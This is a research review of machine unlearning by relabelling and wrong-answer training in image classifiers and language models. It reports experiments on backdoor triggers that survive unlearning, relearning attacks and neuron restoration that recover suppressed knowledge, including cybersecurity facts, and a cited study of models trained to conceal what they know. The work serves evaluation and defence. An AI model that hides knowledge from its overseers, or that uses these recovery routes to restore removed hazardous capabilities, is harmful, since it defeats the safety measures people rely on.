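In July 2026, Habbati and colleagues published the most detailed study of what relabelling leaves in an image classifier. They wanted to know whether SalUn, a popular variant, removes more than ordinary relabelling does. SalUn computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set and selects the half of the weights with the largest gradients, on the assumption that these matter most to the forgotten data. It freezes the rest and trains the selected weights on relabelled forget images and correctly labelled retained ones.

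To test this idea, they started from the same trained ResNet-18 and varied only which weights could change. One version trained the weights SalUn selected, another trained a random half, and a third trained them all. All three used the same loss and learning rate and trained for ten epochs. They removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn, with three random seeds, and did the same for ten CIFAR-100 classes. The table shows how often the nearest-average test, with five examples, recognised other images of the forgotten class.

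| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| Relabelled, all weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Relabelled, SalUn's selection | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Relabelled, random half of the weights | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Relabelled, early layers only | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the first three relabelled versions reduced forget accuracy to 0%, but five examples were enough to recover the class about as well as from the original network. The forgotten class also remained a distinct cluster. Habbati and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 for a compact, isolated group and falls below 0 when images lie closer to another class than to their own. The score was 0.66 in the original network, 0.68 after relabelling with all weights, and −0.09 after retraining.

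SalUn's selection of weights made no practical difference on CIFAR-10. Habbati and colleagues tested for equivalence, because failing to find a difference would be weak evidence by itself. They decided in advance to treat gaps under five percentage points as negligible, and showed that the true gaps were very probably smaller than that. The measured gaps were all below one point. Choosing weights by a different formula, based on squared gradients, gave 93.4%. Selecting anywhere from 10% to 70% of the weights didn't help SalUn either.

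Their explanation for the equivalence is less convincing. Before any weights were frozen, the late layers (the last two of the network's four blocks and the classifier) received about 99% of the squared relabelling gradient on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that every selection changes the same part of the network. But those layers hold about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights, so most of the gradient would fall there even if it were spread evenly.

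They also argue that SalUn selects much the same weights whichever class it has to forget. Its selections for two different classes shared 40% of their combined weights. Two random halves would share 33%, so the result is at least as consistent with selections that differ between classes. The direct comparison with a random half is better evidence that the selection doesn't matter.

### Forcing the change into the early layers

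If relabelling leaves the class intact because it mainly changes the late layers, changing the early layers might remove more of it. Habbati and colleagues tested this by freezing the last block and the classifier, so only the input layer and the first three blocks, about a quarter of the weights, could change.

Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, though training took longer. The early layers now sent the frozen layers different activations for the forgotten images. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe recognised 96.8% of the forgotten class, compared with 98.0% for SalUn and 91.8% for the retrained network. Tripling the learning rate lowered the probe's score only to 96.4%. Relabelling can therefore change the network's answers by altering almost any part of it, and in this experiment the class remained separable whichever part was altered.

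The CIFAR-100 results show that the choice of test can mislead. SalUn and the retrained network both scored 25.5% on the nearest-average test, only three points above an untrained network. Scores also varied widely between runs, from 14.5% to 42.3% for maple trees after SalUn. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes, rather than ten, to detect a five-point difference reliably.

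An owner who used only that test would wrongly conclude that relabelling had matched retraining. The linear probe still recognised 92.5% of the forgotten class after SalUn, against 87.4% after retraining. The drop from 67.9% shows that relabelling had broken up the compact group formed by the original network, but the class was still slightly easier to separate than after retraining.

The original networks trained for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for only 40, which limits what the experiment proves about random relabelling. Cai and colleagues found that missing classes become more recognisable as retraining continues and accuracy improves, so longer retraining might have narrowed the 52-point gap on CIFAR-10.

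The labels also don't seem to have been random. Habbati and colleagues describe drawing a random wrong label, but after unlearning, the networks called most aeroplanes automobiles, most automobiles birds, and most birds cats. Every CIFAR-10 class moved to the next one in the numbered list, and trucks, the last class, became aeroplanes. With SalUn, the next class received between 81% and 96% of the predictions. In CIFAR-100, apples became aquarium fish and lions became lizards, again the next class in alphabetical order. Habbati and colleagues attribute these shifts to similarity between classes in the network, but alphabetical order has nothing to do with similarity. A fixed rule that adds one to each class number would explain the shifts much better.

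If so, the experiment tested something close to Hatua and colleagues' complement rule. When every cat is relabeled as a deer, the network can learn the new labels by still grouping the cats together and giving that group a different label.

### An intact group with a different arrangement

Yong and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite result a month earlier. They compared several unlearning methods with ten retrained networks, using a ResNet-18 and one CIFAR-10 class. Relabelling appears in their table as "Amnesiac", and the CKA columns give the average similarity to the retrained networks.

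| Network | Forget accuracy | Linear probe, forgotten class | CKA, forgotten images | CKA, retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Relabelled | 0% | 74.7% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| Another retrained network | 0% | 45.1% | 0.800 | 0.926 |

After relabelling, the network's representations of the forgotten images were far less similar to a retrained network's than they had been before unlearning. Random variation between training runs can't account for this. Yong and colleagues repeatedly resampled the ten retrained networks to estimate how much they normally differ, and the relabelled network fell outside that range every time.

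They also measured how the average representation moved. On the forgotten images, relabelling moved it in roughly the same direction as retraining (a cosine of 0.80, where 1 means the same direction), but 61% further. On the retained images, the cosine was only 0.43, and the average moved 78% further than under retraining. This resembles the overshoot that flipped labels cause in linear models.

Habbati and colleagues found the forgotten class almost untouched, while Yong and colleagues found its representations heavily altered. Much of this disagreement comes from how they measured the change. Yong and colleagues computed CKA on forgotten images alone, so it measures the arrangement within the class. A class can remain a separate group while the images inside it are rearranged. Yong and colleagues' two-dimensional plot of the representations shows the forgotten class as a distinct cluster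 after relabelling, and their probe recognised far more of the class in the relabelled network than in the retrained one. Both studies therefore found that relabelling left the class easier to recognise than retraining did.

The two studies also use CKA differently. Habbati and colleagues compared unlearned networks with the original one, so a high value means that little has changed. In the last block, similarity on forgotten CIFAR-10 images was between 0.43 and 0.82 after SalUn and between 0.06 and 0.21 after retraining. In Yong and colleagues' table, a high value means that the network resembles a retrained one.

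The two studies' networks differed even before unlearning. The similarity between original and retrained networks averages about 0.12 in one study and 0.58 in the other. Yong and colleagues started all their CIFAR-10 networks from weights already trained on CIFAR-100, which probably made the original and retrained networks more alike. Their "retrained" networks had therefore first learned from many other images, though not from the forgotten ones.

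The new labels may explain the remaining difference. If Yong and colleagues followed Graves and colleagues' method, they gave each forgotten image its own random wrong label. Training would then pull some aeroplanes towards the birds and others towards the trucks, rearranging the class inside the network. A single new label for the whole class does not pull its images in different directions. The optimiser may also matter, since Yong and colleagues used Adam, which scales each weight's steps separately, while Habbati and colleagues used ordinary gradient steps with momentum. Running both label rules on the same network would be a simple way to test whether the labels explain the difference, but nobody has done this yet.

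### Digits, clothes and hidden triggers

Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed one class from small networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST. They compared 14 methods with five retrained networks. One method, marked "RL" (the usual abbreviation for random labelling), reduced forget accuracy to 0% on both datasets.

They then tried to recover the class in two ways. The first was to fit a new last layer on all the classes. The second was to fit a linear map from the unlearned network's features to the original network's, then classify the result with the original last layer. The table shows the share of forgotten images recognised with each method.

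| Network | MNIST: new last layer | MNIST: mapped features | Fashion-MNIST: new last layer | Fashion-MNIST: mapped features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 97.1% | 93.6% | 87.7% |
| Random labelling | 98.5% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| Retrained, range of five | 94–96% | 47–71% | 90–93% | 27–56% |

Random labelling was outside the range of the retrained networks on every measure. With a new last layer, it scored only a few points higher than the retrained networks, because even they scored above 90%. Mapping the features back showed a much larger gap. The map can undo a simple rearrangement of the features, so the result suggests that most of what the original network used to recognise the class was still in the network.

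The new last layer recognised 3s slightly better after relabelling than before. A likely reason is that the random wrong labels train the network to give varied wrong labels to 3s and correct labels to every other digit, which it can do only if it can tell which images are 3s.

Other methods erased more information about the forgotten class than retraining did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also removed the directions in the network's features that best separated that class from the rest. On MNIST, as little as 11% of the class could then be recovered from the mapped features, well below the range for retrained networks. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every measure.

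A larger test of relabelling gave a similar result. After a simplified version of SalUn made a ResNet-18 forget the cats in CIFAR-10, a new last layer recognised 87.6% of them. The figure was 85.1% for the original network and between 64.6% and 67.2% for five retrained networks.

They also tested SalUn on backdoors when the owner has found only a tenth of the poisoned images. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with one of three triggers: a small patch, a faint image blended over the whole picture, or a slight warp. Retraining without the known poisoned images left the backdoor working 76% to 100% of the time. After SalUn, the trigger changed the network's output much less often. The next table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label after SalUn, and how often it did so once a new last layer had been fitted on data that included all the poisoned images. The last column gives the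 same measurement for a network that had never trained on the poisoned images.

| Trigger | After SalUn | After SalUn, new last layer | Clean network, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.1% | 95.0% | 1.5% |
| Blended image | 0.0% | 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Warp | 1.4% | 79.4% | 2.4% |

Relabelling a tenth of the poisoned images was therefore enough to suppress the backdoor, even for triggered images the owner had not relabelled, but the network could still detect the trigger. The blended image is a weaker example of this than the other two, since a new last layer could learn it more than half the time even from a clean network's features.

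### How quickly the old answers return

Probes replace the last layer, while relearning tests let the whole network change. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on five forgotten images until the networks recognised 90% of the class's test images. Foster and colleagues' own method, SSD, shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set.

| Method | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other classes by then |
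|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Relabelling | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SCRUB's rapid recovery means little, because the network no longer recognised any other class. A network that gives every image the same label will correctly label all the images in that class. Relearning speed is therefore informative only alongside accuracy on the retained classes, which had fallen substantially even in the retrained networks. SSD is the clearest case of incomplete forgetting, because it recovered the class sooner than retraining did and lost less accuracy on the other classes.

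The relabelled network never recovered within the time allowed. Most of the retrained networks did learn the class, so relabelling had made it unusually hard to learn, and the failure is not evidence of thorough forgetting. This result, from only three runs on one class, is consistent with the low CKA. If random labels have scattered the aeroplanes internally, the network can learn little from five of them about the rest, whereas a linear probe trained on thousands of labelled aeroplanes can still find what they have in common.

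The backdoor experiment also produced mixed results. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained each network on batches of 120 clean and eight poisoned images. After five steps, the patch worked 87% of the time in the SalUn network and 4% in the clean one. The SalUn network also learned an unfamiliar patch faster, reaching 33% against 5%, so some of its speed was general. With the blended image, the SalUn network was slower than the clean one, at 50% against 88%. With the warp, both were still below 10%. A new last layer had brought back all three triggers, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the information is gone.

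When the forget set consists of scattered examples, a network can recover its old answers without seeing the forgotten images again. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this with image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted*. After unlearning, the classifiers labelled about half of the forget set correctly, as did a retrained network. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised forget accuracy to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%. The unlearned networks must have kept information about the forgotten images, because any resemblance to the retained images would have helped the retrained network too. Unlearned networks were more resistant to relearning when their weights had moved further from the original network's.

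This matters for label inversion because its recovery step is also fine-tuning on the retain set. An owner can therefore test the finished network by copying it and continuing the recovery step on the copy for several more epochs. If accuracy on the forgotten examples rises well above accuracy on comparable unseen images, the network probably still holds some information about the forgotten examples. The test doesn't require a retrained network, though one would make the result easier to interpret.

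The same test is useless when a whole class is removed, because no retained image carries that class's label. For this reason, Habbati and colleagues expected 0% from every network when they included a version that retrained only the last layer on retained images.

### Whether matching answers is enough

One objection is that most people can only send a network inputs and read its answers, so the contents of its hidden layers may not matter if those answers match a retrained network's. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests are useful in that situation, but reply that many developers publish their weights and that an auditor checking a deletion request may also have access to the network's internals.

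The objection is reasonable for an owner who never releases the weights and only needs the network to stop giving certain answers. It is weaker if the network will be trained again, because two networks with identical answers can respond differently to the next training step. The objection also assumes that the relabelled and retrained networks give the same answers, which forget accuracy alone doesn't establish. Yong and colleagues' relabelled and retrained networks both had 0% forget accuracy, but their membership inference scores were 4.2% and 26.3%, respectively.

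Another objection is that these tests require a lot of computation, because they depend on retrained networks. Yong and colleagues trained their ten reference networks in just under an hour in total on a single high-end graphics processor. Such retraining is practical for CIFAR-10 but not for a large model, so they present their tests as a way to evaluate methods on benchmarks rather than to check every deletion.

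Some owners want more than retraining can offer. Cai and colleagues give the example of a service that turns photographs of faces into feature vectors for its customers. When a person asks to be deleted, the service retrains without their photographs, but a customer who has a few photographs of that person can still train a classifier on the service's vectors to recognise them. In a test with a standard face recognition network, the feature layers had been trained in advance and stayed fixed, so retraining the last layer without one person did not change the features. A linear probe still recognised 98.9% of the test photographs of that person.

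The retrained network is therefore the wrong standard if the aim is to make a class unrecognisable. Cai and colleagues' method, ERASE, changes the features that the service sends out, so that those of forgotten classes look like those of randomly chosen remaining classes. On CIFAR-100, a new linear classifier then recognised none of the images from a single removed class and still recognised 78.6% of the others. ERASE can hide a person from customers, but it leaves the network's weights unchanged, so that person's influence remains in the network. It also works only while the service keeps the weights private.

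## Training language models on wrong answers

Label inversion also works on text. The operator gives a question a new answer, just as they would label a photograph of a cat "ship", then fine-tunes a language model on the new pair and uses other text as the retain set.

### The next token as a label

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Each prediction is a classification with one class for every token in the vocabulary, and the label is the token that actually comes next. For a question $x$ with the answer tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is

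$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A new answer changes the labels only where its text differs from the old one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the founding of the World Health Organization as an example. The correct year is 1948. An operator could fine-tune the model on any of these answers:

| Answer used for training | What the model learns |
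|---|---|
| "It was founded in 1948" (the original) | Almost nothing new |
| "It was founded in 1949" (a random wrong answer) | A false date |
| "It was founded in the twentieth century" (a generic answer) | A vaguer reply that is still true |
| "I don't know" | To begin its reply differently |

The wrong and generic answers both change the label after "It was founded in", so training directly lowers the probability of "1948" there. The other tokens in the wrong answer keep their old labels and contribute little to the loss once the model predicts them well. This may be why Deeb and Roger found no significant difference when they computed the loss on the year alone.

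Training on "I don't know" changes the first token of the reply instead. Suppose the model originally begins with "It" 95% of the time and, after writing "It was founded in", continues with "1948" 90% of the time. If the words in between are certain, it gives the right date in about 86% of its replies. This training might reduce the chance of beginning with "It" to 1%, which reduces correct replies to 0.9%. But the training text has no label for what follows "It was founded in", so the model may still continue with "1948" if a question already contains those words. In practice, this probability would probably change too because the positions share weights, but the loss does not require it to.

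The choice of answer also matters under Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols, the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the correct answer $Y$ must have no mutual information:

$$I(U(\theta),\,Y)=0$$

Wrong answers reveal information about the right one, because the operator has to avoid it when choosing them. If a question has four equally likely options, training texts that give all three wrong answers identify the right one. A single wrong answer chosen at random rules out one option, which reveals 0.42 of the 2 bits needed to identify the right answer. "I don't know" reveals nothing, since the operator would use the same text whatever the right answer was. In every case, the weights could still contain the original fact.

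### Wrong, generic and refusal answers

Deeb and Roger call their wrong-answer method Random Incorrect Answer (RIA). For each multiple-choice question, they write one plain sentence per wrong option and train the model on all of them. On average, this pushes the model to divide its probability equally among the wrong options, much like Li and Ghosh's rule for images. A more recent related method, Alternate Preference Optimization (AltPO), rewards plausible alternative answers and penalises the original one.

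Eldan and Russinovich introduced the best-known generic method in 2023, to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They estimated what the model would have written if it had never trained on the books, and trained it on that estimate. This is the right target in principle, since in a linear model, an example is removed exactly when its label is replaced with the prediction of a model retrained without it. Later tests showed that much of the knowledge remained. Lynch and colleagues recovered some of it in 2024, sometimes just by changing the format of the questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite another test, which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it. The ratio for Harry Potter material was the same before and after unlearning.

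Refusal training replaces the answer with a phrase such as "I don't know". This avoids teaching the model false facts, but a model that has never seen a fact often guesses, so a uniform refusal can reveal which topics the owner removed. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary refusal training also damages the model early on, and they propose a different loss, described below.

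Code models give a more recent example of replacement training. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested four ways to stop these models from using outdated library functions, including supervised fine-tuning, the closest of the four to label inversion. Linear probes on the models' internal activations could still distinguish outdated from current functions. A model may need this distinction to avoid the outdated functions, so the result is weaker evidence against deletion than it seems.

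### How a fact differs from a photograph

Unlike a photograph, which is a single fixed input, a fact can be asked for in many ways. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote 15 paraphrases of each question, also tried them alongside unrelated questions and answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if no version elicited it. Compared with asking once, this raised measured forget accuracy (accuracy on the facts meant to be forgotten) by up to 43% after unlearning and by 31% for the original model.

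If a model that never saw a fact has a 5% chance of guessing it on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 54% chance of guessing it at least once in 15 attempts. A test that allows repeated attempts therefore needs either a retrained model for comparison or facts that are hard to guess. Singh and colleagues chose the second option and built a dataset of obscure facts without yes-or-no questions.

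Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a removed fact can persist through correlated information, and they test for this with networks of related facts. For example, a model that has unlearned where a writer was born might work it out from the writer's nationality and school. A retrained model could make the same inference if those facts were in its retain set, so the right target again depends on what data remains.

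Retraining a large language model for each deletion is rarely feasible. Many researchers therefore use TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They fine-tune an existing model on all the authors, then make it unlearn some of them. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the existing model on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute. But facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

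### Bringing back facts by training on others

Deeb and Roger tested both kinds of fact. They assembled questions whose answers reveal little about each other, such as the years of different events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 unlearn all five groups, then retrained it on four (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Retraining on those four groups should not teach the model the answers in the fifth, so any answers that return were probably still in the weights.

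They compared RIA with two other methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the unwanted text. For the main comparison, they used settings that cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on retained material. Their measure was the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

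For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate exceeded 88% for every method. But RIA had lowered accuracy less than the other two methods before the retraining, so some of its high recovery rate reflects questions the model had never stopped answering correctly. For wrong-answer training, the result is therefore evidence of weak forgetting as well as of hidden knowledge.

The result was different for random birthdays, which the model had learned in an extra round of fine-tuning. RIA and gradient difference had recovery rates below 35%, while RMU's remained high. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so there was little trace of them in this test after wrong-answer training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They used only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason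 not to assume that a method that works on fictional facts will also work on facts learned in pretraining.

They also checked whether the test could find knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model birthdays while its later layers were frozen, then froze the earlier layers and used gradient difference to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the facts had to remain in the frozen early layers. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can still miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different way.

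*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers behind the Korean relearning experiment, suggests why recovery is so rapid. If the structure that supports an ability is still in the weights, reconnecting it to the output takes less change than rebuilding it.

### A near-perfect score on fictional authors

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft compared six methods on TOFU, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They first measured "forget quality", the statistical similarity between the unlearned model's behaviour on forgotten questions and that of a model trained without the forgotten authors. The best possible score is 1. They then used a second model to reword 40 questions about two forgotten authors in eight styles, and a third to judge whether the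 replies revealed the answers.

AltPO was the only method that trained on replaced answers. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) and its simplified version, SimNPO, just discourage the original ones.

| Method | What it trains towards | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | Away from the original answer | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | Away from the original answer | 0.999 | 74.7% |
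| AltPO | Plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | Disrupted internal activations | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality, but the judge still counted answers as revealed in 75% of attempts. AltPO's recovery rate was 2.5 percentage points higher than NPO's (eight replies out of 320), so replacing the answer made no clear difference to recovery.

The other two methods change only the prompt. One of them shows the model an incorrect answer before it replies, which resembles label inversion without training. Its forget quality fell from 0.405 with two forgotten authors to 0.006 with twenty. Gupta and colleagues left both prompt-based methods out of the recovery test.

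The recovery rates probably overestimate how much knowledge the model retained. The judge counted a reply as revealing if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person checked ten replies and found that the judge was wrong about three, two of which were invented answers it had counted as leaks. Some answers are also easy to guess. The study's main example of recovery is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never seen data about him could probably guess from his name. The right target for unlearning is the recovery rate of such a model, but Gupta and colleagues do not report one, so it isn't clear how far their rates of 73% to 84% exceed the target.

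Strategic wording may not explain the gap between the two measures either. The most direct of the eight styles recovered between 77.5% and 82.5% of the answers, depending on the method, about as many as most of the more elaborate styles. Forget quality compares statistical patterns over only 40 questions, so it can miss large differences. It also does not measure whether a reply contains the right fact. The study is good evidence that forget quality should not be the only test, but weaker evidence about how much knowledge remained.

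### Multiple choice and free text

The answer format can affect a test's result as much as the wording of the question. Many tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple choice, and *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that this format may not show what a model would write in an open-ended answer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly available models that had unlearned cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, gives the figures. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, the level of guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four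 answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

In a few of these models, restoring dozens of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some right answers rank first again. The methods that 新智元 names do not train on replaced answers, so this result did not test label inversion. But a model trained on wrong answers in one format could have the same weakness, and scoring the full text of the original answer is a simple way to check.

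### Relearning from harmless text

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can bring back forgotten facts even when the new training data contain none of them, which researchers call benign relearning. Owners who fine-tune such a model for an ordinary purpose may therefore recover the facts unintentionally. The usual explanation was that training on text about a related topic brings the facts back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic.

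One experiment made a Llama model with 7 billion parameters unlearn ten TOFU authors, then trained it on new data and tested whether it would give their full names. One set of new data contained other facts about the same authors. The second contained questions about the names of different authors, in nearly the same form as the forgotten questions. The second set brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods tested: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered no names, while training on the second recovered names within a few updates. The model is unlikely to have guessed them, because a reply counted only if it contained the exact full name.

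An earlier benchmark ranked related topics as the most effective, but its datasets differed in size, so the model received more updates from some than from others. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of updates, related topics lost most of their advantage. For Harry Potter material, even meaningless filler text recovered about as much as text about the books.

Questions of the same form tend to have similar representations, and the result fits the way updates spread between such inputs. None of the three methods trains on wrong answers, but training on wrong answers written to a fixed template would probably cause the same problem. To address this, Yoon and colleagues paraphrase the questions to be forgotten into many forms before unlearning. In their tests this reduced benign relearning, made forgetting faster and did less damage to the model's other abilities.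 An operator could do the same before training on wrong answers or refusals.

### Methods that report lasting removal

Singh and colleagues report the best result for a replaced answer. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea" to forgotten questions and to keep its original outputs on retained ones. Its main innovation is the loss. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to the required token. Ordinary cross-entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which JensUn uses, have gradients on the logits with these total sizes:

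$$2(1-q)\qquad\text{and}\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

| Probability of the required token | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

With cross-entropy, the gradient is largest at the start, when the model is very unlikely to answer "No idea". The retained questions provide no opposing gradient then, because the model's outputs on them have not yet changed. Singh and colleagues found that this imbalance damaged the model's general abilities and that further training did not repair them. The Jensen–Shannon loss produces small gradients at the start, so training on the retained questions can counteract the damage as it appears. Its updates shrink again as the model learns the new answer, unlike those of gradient ascent.

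On the JensUn paper's own dataset of obscure facts, the method reduced forget accuracy to 0%, even when a correct answer to any paraphrase of a question counted as remembering the fact. After 400 unlearning steps, training on other topics or on the retain set restored little of the forgotten knowledge. Training on part of the forget set restored little or nothing of the rest. Storing the weights less precisely also revealed little or nothing, though it has exposed forgotten facts in models treated with other methods.

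These tests are stricter than most, so JensUn is the best evidence that training on a new answer can produce lasting forgetting. But they do not show whether the facts have been removed from the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that relearning tests are less reliable for models that have become hard to fine-tune, and long training on one refusal might make a model hard to fine-tune. The result for the image classifier that never relearned aeroplanes is ambiguous for the same reason.

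Other methods resist relearning without using a replacement answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) argues that ordinary updates mostly affect features shared by many kinds of text. Its method removes those features from the update, leaving what is specific to the unwanted facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that ordinary unlearning mainly changes a model's representations along the directions in which they vary most, and that relearning easily reverses these changes. Its method, MCU, concentrates on the other directions.

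They tested both ideas on cybersecurity questions using Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains the model on 80% of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. All three versions in the table start from a method that makes the model's internal outputs unlike the original ones.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – |
| Basic method | 27.3% | 55.8% |
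| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The combined method kept accuracy within seven points of the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. MCU alone helped much less, with accuracy returning to 52.0%. The fragility of older methods can therefore be avoided, but the most resistant method in this comparison changes the representations directly instead of teaching a new answer.

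### Whether a test teaches the fact again

A relearning test is fair only if the new training could not supply the missing answers. Feng and colleagues tested this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU dataset of fictional authors existed. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors and tested it on questions about others. Accuracy rose significantly although the model had never seen anything about the second group, so the questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option. An unlearned model could benefit from the same patterns, and a tester would mistake the improvement for recovered memory.

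They make a similar argument about prompts that a computer has optimised to extract answers. Such a prompt can be long enough to encode about 1,500 bits, and the answers recovered in one well-known test amount to about 1,430. Capacity alone doesn't show that the prompt contained the answers, and the optimiser had used fewer than ten questions, whose answers come to less than 20 bits. In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, and the prompt raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have transferred answers from the first model or helped the ordinary model use what it had already learned.

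The objection is serious for multiple-choice questions about fictional authors. It applies less to Deeb and Roger's historical dates, since learning the years of 628 events would not normally reveal the years of 157 others. Their birthday test also included the necessary control, a model that had never seen the facts. The objection hardly applies to the full names that Yoon and colleagues recovered, because nobody could infer them from the names of other authors.

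Reading the model's internal activations avoids the problem, because it doesn't require training the model again. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) measures whether a model internally recognises the right answer. For models trained to conceal what they knew, recognition stayed at 0.85, compared with about 0.30 for facts they had never known. After RMU, recognition in one model fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to its level of 0.35 for unknown facts. In another, it fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU. It fell to 0.51 after NPO, which the paper calls a partial drop.

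This can be consistent with the high recovery rates after RMU, because RMU disrupts activations, so a test that reads them may find nothing even if the weights still contain the fact. Deeb and Roger mention that linear probes fail on RMU models from which others have recovered the answers. A low internal score is therefore more convincing for methods that don't target activations.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use a retrained model as the standard. They run the original model on a question it is meant to forget, replace its activations at one layer with those of the retrained model, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer drops. They repeat this with the unlearned model's activations. If the drop is 2.0 with the retrained model's activations and 0.5 with the unlearned model's, the unlearned model has erased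 a quarter of the knowledge that the retrained model lacks at that layer. Averaged over layers and questions, the score runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for a match with retraining.

To check the score, they used 30 models that had seen the forgotten facts and 30 that had not. Given one model of each kind, the score ranked the pair correctly 97% of the time. A common measure of word overlap with the original answer did so 72% of the time, and centred kernel alignment 65%. They also tested the measures' stability on 150 unlearned models from eight methods, three of which train on refusals or alternative answers. The test requires a retrained model, so a model's owner can use it for fictional authors but rarely for facts learned in pretraining.
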